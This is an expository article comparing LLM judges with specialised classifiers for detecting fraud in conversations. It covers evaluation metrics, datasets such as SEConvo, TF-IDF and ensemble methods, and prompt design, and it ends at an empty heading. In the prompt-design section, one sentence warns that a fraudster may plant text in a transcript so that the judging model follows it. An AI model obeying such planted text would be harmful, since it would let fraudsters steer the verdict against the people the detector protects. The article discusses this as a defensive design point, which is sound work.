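# Using a general-purpose language model to judge whether a conversation is fraudulent: accuracy, response time and cost against specialised classifiers

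## What an LLM judge of conversations does

An LLM judge of conversations is a general-purpose large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that follows written instructions to classify a conversation as fraudulent or benign from its transcript. It has no training specific to this task. The older alternative is a specialised classifier, a much smaller model that learns the task from conversations people have already labelled. Either can flag a conversation as suspected fraud so that somebody can block it, warn the possible victim or investigate further. The two differ in the preparation they need, their response time, their cost per answer and the mistakes they make.

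Much of this fraud is social engineering, in which the fraudster talks the victim into handing over information or money. In an invented example, a woman who presents herself as the coordinator of a research institute writes to a soil chemist on a professional networking site. She says that she liked his last paper and that her institute pays outside specialists to co-author reports. He is interested, so she describes the topic and the deadline. Then she asks for his birth date for the contract file and, two messages later, for his card details, saying that the institute's data portal charges a small, refundable fee. The same week, another stranger compliments the paper and invites him to a workshop. She describes the programme and asks for his e-mail address so that she can send the schedule.

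No single message reliably separates the two. The opening of the co-author offer imitates ordinary outreach and would pass as it, and any personnel department might ask for a birth date. The signs of fraud are the poor fit between the requests and their stated purpose, and the order in which the requests arrive: people do not normally pay to start a paid job, and the fee came up only after the chemist had agreed. A change of topic within a conversation, called a drift, does not settle the question either, because the legitimate workshop invitation also moves from science to logistics. In *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2025) note that in SEConvo, a corpus of synthetic outreach conversations, intent becomes visible only as the dialogue unfolds, and legitimate exchanges may contain proportionate requests for contact details.

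### Two ways of answering

A specialised classifier turns the conversation into numbers and the numbers into a score. Logistic regression, the method with which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce text classification, shows the steps most plainly. A program measures some properties of the text, called features. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

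z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then converts z to a number p between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability that the conversation is fraudulent. If p exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, the program flags the conversation.

Suppose the features are the numbers of mentions of birth dates (weight 1.2), cards or fees (1.5) and e-mail addresses (0.4), with b = −2. The co-author offer mentions one birth date, one card and one fee, so z = 1.2 + 3.0 − 2 = 2.2 and p = 0.90. The workshop invitation mentions one e-mail address, so z = 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 and p = 0.17.

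Those weights are made up. A real classifier learns its weights from labelled conversations. Training starts with weights set to zero or small random values. It then repeatedly compares the classifier's score for a conversation with the label a person gave it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Newer classifiers also learn the features. One example is an encoder such as BERT, a small transformer neural network that reads a text and outputs class scores. Some detectors are ensembles, which combine the answers of several classifiers, for example by majority vote.

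All of them have a limitation that OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of two models for content moderation, describes. The classifier is trained only on labelled examples, without the written definition of the offence, and has to infer from the examples where the labellers drew the line. If the definition changes, the classifier has to be retrained.

An LLM judge classifies a conversation by applying a definition given in its prompt. In the revised version of their study (October 2026), Şenol and colleagues instruct the model to call a conversation malicious if the person who started it tries to get sensitive information, money or access under a pretext, and benign if any information requested is proportionate and plausible for the stated purpose. The transcript follows, with numbered messages. The model replies with a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, the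 numbers of the messages that support the label, and a rationale of at most 40 words. An ordinary program then extracts the label from the reply.

This judgement required no labelled conversations. The model's knowledge of pretexts, and of what workshop organisers ordinarily ask for, comes from its general training on text, and the prompt supplies the definition. This is zero-shot prompting; few-shot prompting adds a few labelled examples to the instructions. Changing the definition means editing a paragraph of the prompt. Measuring how often the judge is right still requires labelled conversations.

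The definition also leaves room for interpretation, because "proportionate" has no precise threshold. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a paper on models settling contested terms, notes that even a fairly detailed rubric leaves borderline cases in which the model has to decide whether the criterion applies. If the workshop organiser had asked for a passport number to book a flight, two careful people might disagree about whether the request was proportionate, but a judge restricted to two labels would still return one of them. The rationale is of limited help here. Jurafsky and Martin warn that prompted models often hallucinate (produce false statements) and may not be able to explain why they chose a class. A reviewer may find the rationale useful, but it is more generated text and doesn't record how the model arrived at the label.

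The LLM judge is also slower. Logistic regression needs little more than a round of multiplications, and an encoder passes the text through its network once. An LLM reads the prompt and then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token takes another pass through a network that is usually far larger. OpenAI's guide *Latency optimization* gives a rule of thumb that halving the output may cut the waiting time by about half, while halving the prompt may save only 1 to 5 percent. Unless the transcript is enormous, its length therefore affects response time less than the length of the reply does. A judge that answers in one word should finish well before the same model would if it also wrote a rationale. The guide also advises developers not to default to an LLM where a faster classical method would work.

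### What the LLM can be used for

A first-pass judge is an LLM that reads every conversation and labels it fraudulent or benign. It does the whole job of a specialised classifier, so it could replace one.

A second-pass judge reads only the conversations that another detector has flagged. OpenAI describes such an arrangement in its own moderation of topics such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out potentially relevant content and a slower reasoning model reviews it. The LLM's task may differ between the first and second pass. On the first pass, Şenol and colleagues ask for a malicious or benign label. On the second, a detector has already found a drift in the conversation, and the judge decides whether it is a genuine shift or a fraud attempt.

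An LLM can also label stored conversations for training a specialised classifier, before any detector goes live. Speed hardly matters here, and the LLM never processes a live conversation. However, its errors affect more than the conversations it labels, because the classifier learns from wrong labels just as it does from right ones.

Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, distinguishes seven roles for an LLM in a working fraud system, including explanation generator, reviewer assistant and investigating agent. A first-pass judge is what Gabani calls a classifier, and a second-pass judge is closest to the survey's "escalation component". Gabani excluded papers that used an LLM only for offline labelling, and roughly a dozen that used the term "LLM" for a BERT-type encoder. Such an encoder, when trained on labelled conversations,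 is a specialised classifier even if a paper calls it an LLM.

### Judging intent and grading answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for using a strong LLM instead of human raters to grade chatbots' answers. The judge picked the better of two answers, scored a single answer, or graded an answer against a reference solution.

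Most people still use "LLM judge" to mean a model that grades the output of other models. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) distinguishes LLMs that evaluate another system's output from LLMs that produce labels, and treats labelling as closer to ordinary classification. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* uses the term more broadly, for an LLM that applies a rubric or policy to any content, whether a person or a model wrote it. A first-pass judge of fraud fits only this broader sense. A second-pass judge is a mixed case, because it reads what people wrote but in effect reviews another detector's alarm.

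Someone who grades chatbot answers usually wants to know which answer people would prefer, so agreement with human raters is the standard. In fraud detection the standard is a fact, such as whether the coordinator meant to rob the chemist, and human labels are evidence of that fact that can be wrong. The judge of a conversation also classifies a single transcript, with no rival answer to compare it with, and a fraudster has a stake in the verdict and may write with the detector in mind. A model's record as a grader is therefore weak evidence of its skill at recognising fraud, and the known biases of graders, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, may carry over only in part.

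### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a detector of either kind has read 100 conversations, of which 20 are known to be fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The 8 benign conversations that the detector flagged are false alarms. Recall is the share of fraudulent conversations that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are fraudulent, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 88 of 100.

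Accuracy in that sense misleads when one class is rare. A program that let everything pass would judge 80 of these conversations correctly but catch no fraud. In a more extreme example from Jurafsky and Martin, 100 tweets in a million are about a certain pie company. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is right 99.99% of the time but useless to the company, because it finds none of those 100 tweets.

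Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values than the ordinary average, so excellent recall cannot make up for very poor precision. F1 for the fraudulent class in the table is 0.727. The benign class has a precision of 72 out of 76 and a recall of 72 out of 80, which gives an F1 of 0.923. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.825. The program that lets everything pass has an F1 of 0 on fraud and 0.889 on benign conversations, so its macro-F1 is 0.444. Macro-F1 weights both classes equally by convention and does not reflect how much worse a missed fraud may be than a false alarm, or the reverse.

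The base rate is the share of all monitored conversations that are fraudulent. It is 20% in the table and presumably much lower on a platform where most conversations are honest. A lower base rate reduces precision even if the detector itself doesn't change. The detector in the table catches 80% of frauds and flags 10% of benign conversations. Among 10,000 conversations with 100 frauds, it would flag 80 frauds and 990 benign conversations, so its precision would drop from 67% to 7.5% while its recall stayed at 80%. Precision measured on a test set in which half the conversations are fraudulent is therefore a poor guide to how many of the conversations flagged for a reviewer will be frauds.

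A second-pass judge behind this detector would read only those 1,070 flagged conversations instead of all 10,000. A perfect judge would remove all 990 false alarms, but it would not catch the 20 frauds that the detector missed, because it would never receive them.

The choice between an LLM judge and a specialised classifier depends on accuracy (in the broad sense that covers all of these measures), latency (the time from sending a conversation to receiving the verdict) and cost (the money spent per verdict). Gabani argues that the case for putting an LLM into a live fraud workflow has to cover latency and cost as well as performance on a test set, and asks what share of cases will go to the LLM and whether the benefit of each call justifies its price at the expected volume.

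The importance of each quantity depends on the use. A warning that must appear before the chemist types in his card number can take a few seconds at most, while an overnight review of closed conversations can take hours. At a tenth of a cent per verdict, a first-pass judge costs $10 a day on a site with 10,000 conversations a day and $100,000 a day on one with 100 million.

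## Labelled conversations and the classifier trained on them

A specialised classifier learns whatever distinction its labellers made, so its quality depends first on who labelled which conversations. Şenol and colleagues trained and tested theirs on SEConvo, which Ai, Kumarage and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 1,400 conversations, all written by OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4-Turbo, in which a stranger approaches somebody about academic collaboration, academic funding, journalism or recruitment.

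People labelled 400 of the conversations, 215 as malicious and 185 as benign. They also rated how ambiguous each one was, and judged 57 to be highly ambiguous. Those 57 are still labelled malicious or benign, but a detector result that differs from one of those labels may be defensible. A perfect score on this corpus would therefore be suspicious.

The official split assigns 40 of the 400 conversations to training (24 malicious, 16 benign) and 360 to testing (191 malicious, 169 benign), whereas most machine-learning splits keep the larger part for training. Forty examples are plenty for a few-shot prompt but very few for a classifier trained only on them. A program that called every test conversation malicious would have an accuracy of 0.53 and a macro-F1 of 0.35.

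The labels for the other 1,000 conversations come from the simulated sender's instructions. A conversation counts as malicious if the sender was told to extract sensitive information. These labels cost nothing, and they make the sender's intent certain, which it rarely is with real people. But they describe the instructions, not the text. If a simulated fraudster chats about soil carbon and never asks for anything, the conversation still counts as malicious, although a human labeller would probably call it benign. A classifier trained on the 400 human labels and tested on these 1,000 conversations is therefore scored against a slightly different definition of "malicious" from the one it learned.

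### What text from one generator can test

Synthetic conversations expose nobody's private messages, so researchers can share them freely and rerun each other's tests. In SEConvo, the same model wrote both the malicious and the benign conversations, on the same subjects, so a classifier can't separate the classes just by recognising where the text came from. This makes the corpus suitable for a fair comparison of two methods on the same task.

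This comparison can't show how either method would do on text from elsewhere. A language model uses certain phrases often, and may use some of them more when instructed to deceive. A word-counting classifier can score well by detecting these phrases, without having learned much about fraud. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge in the revision that such patterns may favour their classifier, and that the 1,000 extra conversations are new to it but don't come from new sources.

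In *Honeypot LLM*, Eder (2025) tested how well classifiers detect fraud in conversations from a new source, using exchanges with real fraudsters. Eder had GPT-4o play an elderly woman from Ohio and reply to scammers by e-mail, Instagram and Telegram, which produced 903 conversations. A second corpus, ScamBait, held e-mail exchanges between scammers and volunteers who deliberately waste the scammers' time. Eder trained word-based classifiers on the e-mail part of one corpus and tested them on both. One of them, trained on ScamBait, caught 98% of the frauds in ScamBait's test set but only 54% of those in the new corpus. Training on the new corpus caused no such drop, with a recall of 85% on that corpus and 89% on ScamBait.

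The most influential words in a closely related pair of classifiers suggest why. The classifier trained on ScamBait relied on "mr" and "bless", which reflect habits of polite address, while the one trained on the new corpus relied on "beneficiary", "payment" and "bitcoin". Eder had already deleted "cindy", "jenkins" and "enron" from the texts, any of which would have revealed a text's class. The bait persona was named Cindy Jenkins, and part of the benign class came from the company Enron's e-mails.

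The SEConvo team also built ConvoSentinel, an LLM-based detection pipeline, and reported a macro-F1 of 0.80 on the dataset's official test split. On a newer simulated corpus, *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) reports F1 scores between 0.54 and 0.71 for ConvoSentinel running on GPT-4o, and between 0.40 and 0.59 on Llama 3. The lower scores are consistent with the concern that the detector performs worse on new data, but the two studies differ in more than the corpus, so I would not treat the drop as a precise measure of that effect.

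Many other corpora share this limitation. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses phone-scam dialogues generated by a single model, Llama 3 70B. *Arabic Scam and Legitimate Call Conversation Dataset (ASLC-448)* (Tawfik, 2026) contains 448 simulated calls in nine varieties of Arabic.

### Real messages and phone calls

Real messages are harder to label, mainly because nobody knows for certain what the sender wanted. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 of them and gave their labellers a third option, "uncertain", for cases that even an expert could not decide without more information, such as the sender's address or the site behind a link.

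| Source | Scam | Clean | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forum on scams | 716 | 118 | 436 | 1,270 |
| Google Images | 300 | 151 | 164 | 615 |
| Paid contributors (Mechanical Turk) | 279 | 376 | 202 | 857 |
| Total | 1,295 | 645 | 802 | 2,742 |

The labellers could not decide 29% of the cases. The share was 33% in a private set of 59,991 samples that a security company used to repeat the experiments. In SEConvo, 57 of the 400 conversations (14%) were highly ambiguous, but this figure measures something different from the other two. Most of the real samples are screenshots of one or two messages without context, while SEConvo's labellers had the whole conversation. The Reddit posts also come from people who were already asking "is this a scam?", so doubtful cases are bound to be common among them.

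The row for paid contributors is unexpected because Topcuoglu and colleagues had asked these contributors for screenshots of legitimate messages, yet the labellers judged a third of the submissions to be scams. Somebody should therefore read messages collected this way before using them as benign examples.

With only two labels, labellers must put undecidable conversations in one class or the other, which hides the uncertainty and trains the classifier on labels that may be close to random. Keeping a third label for uncertain conversations takes little extra work. The developer can leave these conversations out of training and report results on them separately.

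Police forces and regulators have recordings of fraudulent phone calls but few of ordinary ones. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) uses 14,030 real voice-phishing calls from the Korean National Police Agency. Its benign calls come from financial consultations, a general corpus of Korean dialogue and simulated calls from police officers to citizens. It is easy to tell a threatening fake prosecutor from two friends discussing lunch, so a classifier's score on that task is weak evidence of how it would handle a real call from a bank.

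*Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (2025) makes this criticism of most earlier work. Its dataset combines 219 authentic phishing transcripts with everyday talk and conversations about finance and insurance, and it adds a test set of legitimate calls designed to look like phishing. Such look-alikes produced a higher rate of false alarms in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), although the detector there is built on an LLM. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary benign dialogues and 5 of 76 benign conversations that resembled scams (6.6%). Two of the five were among ten harmless wrong-number conversations. With only 76 conversations, the true rate for look-alikes could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

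Speech recognition errors may do little harm to fraud detection in phone calls. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) compared LLMs on corrected and uncorrected transcripts of 100 calls and found almost no difference. The sample is small and covers one language, but the result suggests paying for labels before paying for hand-corrected transcripts, which are expensive.

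### From words to ten numbers

The logistic regression in the earlier example counted three hand-picked things. In the October 2026 revision, Şenol and colleagues instead give a weight to every word and every pair of neighbouring words. Their program first drops common English words such as "the" and "of", along with any term that occurs in only one conversation, and keeps at most 20,000 terms. It then weights each term t in each conversation d by a scheme called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

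weight(t, d) = (1 + ln tf(t, d)) × idf(t)

idf(t) = ln((1 + N) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

Here tf is the number of times the term occurs in the conversation, N is the number of conversations and df is the number of conversations that contain the term. A term that does not occur in the conversation gets a weight of 0. The second line is the default in scikit-learn, the software library used for the revision's classifiers.

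Suppose 9 of 40 conversations contain "birth date" and 31 contain "research". In a conversation that mentions "birth date" twice and "research" three times, TF-IDF gives "birth date" a weight of (1 + 0.69) × (1.41 + 1) = 4.08 and "research" a weight of (1 + 1.10) × (0.25 + 1) = 2.62. "Birth date" weighs more, although it occurs less often in this conversation, because fewer conversations contain it. TF-IDF measures how distinctive a term is without using the labels, so the classifier has to learn later whether the term points to fraud.

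The scheme discards almost all of the order. A conversation gets nearly the same weights whether the fee comes up at the start or after the chemist has agreed. In *One Size Fits All?*, Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave four LLMs real Chinese phone calls, either in full or only as counts of selected keywords. Accuracy was 0.96 to 0.98 on the full text but only 0.49 to 0.83 on the counts, and the models' explanations relied on words such as "police" and "account" regardless of context. This test is harder than the one a trained classifier faces, because the LLMs had not been trained to interpret the counts, but training cannot restore information that the counts leave out.

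The result so far is a table X with a row for each conversation and a column for each term, which can mean thousands of columns for 40 labelled rows. With so many columns a classifier can always find some accidental combination of words that separates the 40 examples perfectly. Truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) shrinks the table. It approximates X by a product of three smaller tables,

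X ≈ UΣVᵀ,

in which V has only ten columns. Each column of V is a blend of terms that tend to vary together. One blend might, for example, give high weights to "birth date", "home address" and "contract". Multiplying a conversation's row of weights x by V yields ten numbers, z = xV, which the program rescales so that every conversation's list has the same length. Most of the classifiers work with these ten numbers and nothing else.

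### Nine candidates and a vote

Şenol and colleagues tested nine models in both versions of the study, five of which learn from labels. Nearest neighbours (kNN) classifies a conversation by the labels of the most similar training conversations. A support vector machine (SVM) draws the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. A random forest builds many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes, while XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Naive Bayes estimates how typical each term is of each class and combines the estimates. In the revision, Naive Bayes uses the TF-IDF weights directly, without the reduction to ten numbers.

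The remaining four (k-means, DBSCAN, Gaussian mixtures and ImpKmeans) are clustering methods, which group conversations by similarity without using the labels. The groups don't show which one is malicious, so the revision uses the training labels to identify it.

The revision chooses each model's settings, such as the number of neighbours, by inner cross-validation on the 40 training conversations. The program divides these into five parts with a similar mix of classes, trains on four parts, scores the fifth and repeats until each part has been scored once. It keeps the setting with the best average macro-F1 and selects the three best models the same way, without using the test labels. The weakness is that each part contains only eight conversations, so a single verdict changes the accuracy on that part by 12.5 percentage points.

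On the official split the procedure picked an SVM with a curved boundary, a random forest of 300 trees and kNN with three neighbours. The final verdict is a majority vote. Take the co-author offer to the soil chemist, with invented numbers:

- **kNN** finds one malicious neighbour at distance 0.4 and two benign ones at distances 0.9 and 1.0. Closer neighbours count for more, in proportion to 1 divided by the distance, so the malicious side has 2.5 and the benign side 1.1 + 1.0 = 2.1. The vote is malicious.
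- **The random forest** has 171 trees for malicious and 129 for benign. The vote is malicious.
- **The SVM** places the conversation slightly on the benign side of its boundary. The vote is benign.

The ensemble flags the conversation by two votes to one. When Şenol and colleagues cross-validated on all 400 labelled conversations, the three members disagreed on 14% of them.

That may be why the vote helps so little, since classifiers that make the same mistakes can't correct each other. In five-fold cross-validation on the 400 conversations, repeated five times with 320 used for training each time, the ensemble had a mean macro-F1 of 0.857, the same as the SVM alone. The forest had 0.855 and kNN 0.842. A developer could reasonably start with the SVM and add the other two only if they help on the developer's own data.

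The best model on one dataset may not be the best on another. In *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection*, a study of fraud by text message, XGBoost with TF-IDF had the highest accuracy, at 72.5%. XGBoost's best accuracy on SEConvo's official split was similar, at 73.9%, but the other four models that learn from labels all had higher best results.

### Fitting the representation on the test texts

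Fitting TF-IDF and SVD requires texts but no labels. The idf values depend on how many conversations contain each term, and V depends on which terms vary together. A developer can estimate both from the training conversations alone (inductive fitting) or add the texts of the test conversations, without their labels (transductive fitting). Transductive fitting is legitimate and doesn't leak the test labels, but it assumes that all the conversations to be scored are available before the first verdict.

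With 40 labels, this choice matters more than the choice of model. In the 2025 version, the table gives accuracy; in the revision, it gives accuracy and macro-F1 on the official split.

| Model | 2025 accuracy | Revision, inductive: accuracy / macro-F1 | Revision, transductive: accuracy / macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.80 | 0.586 / 0.466 | 0.822 / 0.820 |
| Random forest | 0.72 | 0.722 / 0.718 | 0.803 / 0.802 |
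| kNN | 0.81 | 0.614 / 0.520 | 0.789 / 0.787 |
| XGBoost | 0.71 | 0.689 / 0.686 | 0.739 / 0.738 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.78 | 0.756 / 0.742 | 0.706 / 0.670 |
| k-means | 0.22 | 0.456 / 0.313 | 0.500 / 0.487 |
| DBSCAN | 0.51 | 0.581 / 0.455 | 0.561 / 0.495 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.23 | 0.567 / 0.426 | 0.575 / 0.571 |
| ImpKmeans | 0.79 | 0.567 / 0.431 | 0.414 / 0.379 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.82 | 0.633 / 0.554 | 0.808 / 0.806 |

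The ensemble's macro-F1 is 0.806 with the test texts, level with good LLM judges on this split, but drops to 0.554 without them, which would be too low to be of much use. The SVM is affected most. Its inductive macro-F1 of 0.466 is so far below its accuracy of 0.586 that it must have put most conversations into one class. A plausible reason is that ten blends of words derived from only forty texts capture peculiarities of those texts, so the ten numbers computed for a new conversation carry very little information about it.

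Naive Bayes, which doesn't use the ten numbers, does better inductively than transductively, and its score of 0.742 is far above the inductive ensemble's. Voting may even make the ensemble's results worse, because if it also consists of the SVM, kNN and the random forest in the inductive setting, the two weak members can outvote the forest. Naive Bayes or a random forest alone is probably the better choice for somebody with 40 labelled texts and no others.

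More labels narrow the gap. Şenol and colleagues varied the number of labelled training conversations within each cross-validation fold and selected the ensemble afresh each time:

| Labelled conversations | Macro-F1, transductive | Macro-F1, inductive |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.742 | 0.602 |
| 80 | 0.813 | 0.729 |
| 160 | 0.838 | 0.752 |
| 320 | 0.874 | 0.825 |

The difference shrinks from about 0.14 to about 0.05. The inductive ensemble gains 0.127 from the second 40 labels, more than from the next 240, and its score is still rising at 320. Each point is a rough estimate because it uses one subsample per fold. The transductive ensemble reached 0.806 with the official 40 labels but 0.742 here with other sets of 40, so which 40 are drawn presumably matters a good deal.

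A warning for the chemist has to appear while his conversation is running, so the classifier can't wait for a batch of test conversations, and the inductive figures are the relevant ones. On the 1,000 extra conversations, an SVM trained on all 400 human labels had a macro-F1 of 0.878 transductively and 0.820 inductively. The inductive SVM had a recall of 0.990 but a precision of 0.744. If half of the 1,000 conversations are malicious, as the published scores imply, it flagged about a third of the benign ones. On a platform where nearly everyone is honest, that many false alarms would be unmanageable without a higher threshold.

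A platform normally has a store of old, unlabelled conversations. It can estimate the idf values and V from those, train the classifier on the labelled conversations, and then score each new conversation as it arrives. This should recover part of the gap, but the revision reports results only for two settings on either side of this arrangement, not for the arrangement itself.

Another option is a pre-trained embedding model, which converts any text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, without needing other conversations. An SVM on such embeddings reached 0.851 on the 1,000, between the two TF-IDF results. Transductive fitting works as it stands for an overnight review of closed conversations, if the program retrains the classifier after each refit.

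### ImpKmeans in the two versions

The ensemble in the 2025 version instead combined SVM, kNN and ImpKmeans. Şenol had published ImpKmeans in 2024 as an improvement on k-means, the standard clustering method, which places several centres among the data points and assigns each point to the nearest one. ImpKmeans chooses better starting positions for the centres by first estimating where the points are densest.

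In the 2025 version, ImpKmeans had an accuracy of 0.79, almost as good as the best classifier. In the revision, its accuracy is 0.414 with transductive fitting and 0.567 with inductive fitting. Labelling every test conversation malicious would give 0.531. According to the revision, all the clustering methods stay close to chance, and a random forest is now the third model in the ensemble.

The way the groups were named may be part of the explanation. The 2025 version reports an accuracy of 0.22 for k-means and 0.23 for Gaussian mixtures. With two classes, these scores are too low to be due to chance. If each method made two groups, swapping the names "real" and "fake" would have raised the scores to 0.78 and 0.77. ImpKmeans, at 0.79, would then have had almost no advantage over ordinary k-means except correctly named groups.

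Swapped names can't fully explain the difference, because swapping them in the revision would raise the transductive result only to 0.586. The revision also changed the text representation, from principal component analysis to SVD with ten dimensions, and the way of choosing settings. Whatever the cause, the 0.79 is not a good reason to use a clustering method in a fraud detector. The ensemble's accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.808 between versions, so replacing ImpKmeans made little difference on the official split.

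### Ensembles of encoders

Encoders process the text in order instead of counting words. Pre-training gives them a general knowledge of language, and further training on labelled examples adapts it to the task. *JurEE not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) describes an ensemble of encoders that checked messages to a bank's chatbot. This task is related to fraud detection but easier in one respect, because JurEE classified single messages rather than whole conversations.

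JurEE was built on DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder with 184 million parameters. It had six classes: ordinary banking questions, harmful content, off-topic requests, attacks on the system, complaints and signs of a vulnerable customer. It gave each class a probability between 0 and 1 and chose the class with the highest. For a safe-or-unsafe verdict, it used the highest probability among the five classes other than banking questions. Because each class had its own probability, a bank could set a lower threshold for signs of a vulnerable customer than for complaints.

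JurEE's roughly 41,000 training examples came from the bank's own chatbots, published datasets and LLMs that rewrote real examples as different customers might phrase them. The LLMs also produced counterfactuals, in which a small change turns a harmless question into an attack. A filter kept a synthetic example only if an LLM gave it the intended label when labelling it afresh. JurEE reached an F1 of 0.92 on 2,175 test examples, well above the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o judges of the time. The test examples had the same mix of classes and sources as the training data, so the result has the same weakness as SEConvo's.

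The ensemble mattered little, much as it did for Şenol and colleagues. The main version of JurEE had a shared embedding layer with separate transformer layers and outputs above it. Six fully separate small encoders scored 0.89, against 0.88 for one small encoder and 0.91 for one base-size encoder. The six took over 30 times as long as the single small one to process the test set. The amount of training data mattered more. Nasrabadi trained on 500, 1,000, 10,000 and 42,000 examples and found the largest gain between 1,000 and 10,000, but few people who want to detect fraud in conversations have that many labels.

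With fewer labels, results on fraud are weaker. Eder used BERT, without adapting it, to convert conversations into numbers for a logistic regression. Recall on the new corpus was 40%, compared with 74% for logistic regression with TF-IDF. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, so the program has to cut or split longer conversations.

Topcuoglu and colleagues adapted BERT with 400 examples for each of their three labels. It classified 59% of their test samples correctly, but only 39% of the security company's 59,991 samples. The LLM they also tested was nearly as accurate on the company's samples as on their test samples. They suggest that retraining BERT on examples from the new source might close the gap, but that would mean paying for new labels whenever the source changes.

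## Writing the prompt and reading the verdict

An LLM judge doesn't need newly labelled conversations when fraudsters change their approach, but someone has to write its prompt, and a program has to extract the verdict from its reply. The classification prompt that Şenol and colleagues used in the October 2026 revision of the SEConvo study is a useful example because it is short and each part has a clear purpose.

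### Defining fraud

The model applies the prompt's definition by judging whether the person who started the conversation is using a pretext, and whether any requests are proportionate and plausible for their stated purpose.

The test of proportion matters because a request for personal information is not enough to identify fraud. Of the 400 labelled conversations, 316 contain such a request, for example for a birth date or an e-mail address, but only 215 are malicious, so at least 101 benign conversations contain one. If the prompt defined fraud simply as asking for personal information, a model that applied the definition perfectly would be right about at most 299 of the 400 conversations, or about 75%. The model has to compare each request with its purpose to distinguish the workshop organiser who wants an e-mail address from the coordinator who wants a card number.

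The definition also specifies whose behaviour to judge. In SEConvo the possible fraudster always writes first. On a marketplace the fraudster may be the person who answers an advertisement, so the prompt would have to cover both sides.

Lengthening the definition of fraud in a prompt does not always make the verdicts more accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The models checked 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the correct answers. Detailed prompts hardly changed their accuracy but made them stricter: the share of their errors that came from accepting a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. Judging fraud, which has no answer key, is probably closer to the study's task of rating how toxic a sentence is. People disagree more about toxicity,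 and on that task detailed prompts with examples cut the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Anyone who lengthens a definition of fraud should check missed frauds and false alarms separately, because one can rise while the other falls, leaving accuracy unchanged.

### The transcript and the reply

The SEConvo prompt numbers the messages so that the model can refer to them. Times may be worth adding, since a fee demanded ten minutes after the first greeting looks different from one demanded after a month. *Victim as a Service* (2025), which describes a system that engages scammers in conversation, converts each message into JSON, a structured text format, with fields for the time, platform and message. Speaker names should be neutral, because "attacker" and "target" would reveal the answer. The prompt also needs a clear boundary between instructions and transcript,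 or the model may follow a sentence that the fraudster wrote for it.

The reply is a JSON object too, and the order of its fields can matter. An LLM writes from beginning to end, so a verdict in the first field can't depend on an explanation in the last one. A developer who wants the explanation to inform the verdict has to ask for it first, unless the model already reasons before it replies.

Requiring JSON probably does little harm here. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite experiments by Tam and colleagues (2024), in which such constraints tended to worsen open-ended reasoning but left classification unaffected or improved it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON object somewhere in their reply, but that only a few consistently returned nothing else. A program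 should therefore search the reply for the object.

A developer could use the confidence field to set a threshold, as with a classifier, and flag only conversations that the judge labels malicious with a confidence above, say, 0.8. This works well only if the numbers are calibrated, so that about nine in ten verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right. The model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its reply, so calibration isn't guaranteed, and the developer has to check it on labelled conversations.

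The message numbers the model cites as support are easier to check. A program can confirm that those messages exist, and a reviewer can go straight to the request for card details without reading twenty messages about soil. A correct citation still doesn't prove that the model based its verdict on that message.

### Allowing "uncertain"

The SEConvo prompt allows only two labels. Topcuoglu and colleagues also let the LLMs answer "uncertain", as their human labellers had for 29% of the real messages they collected. Judging by the published scores, with a plain prompt the strongest model, listed as ChatGPT 4o1, called about 11% of the messages uncertain, while GPT-4 Turbo called about 38% uncertain. ChatGPT 4o1 found 23% of the messages that the labellers had called uncertain, and 58% of its "uncertain" verdicts matched theirs.

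A second prompt told the models to answer "uncertain" if the arguments for and against a scam were about equally convincing. GPT-4 Turbo's share of "uncertain" verdicts rose to about 58%. Mistral 7B, a small model, labelled about 92% of cases "uncertain" and recognised only 10% of the scams. If uncertain cases go to human reviewers, a model like Mistral 7B saves them almost no work. The "uncertain" label is still worth having, but a test needs to report how often the judge uses it as well as how often its other verdicts are right.

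### The second-pass prompt

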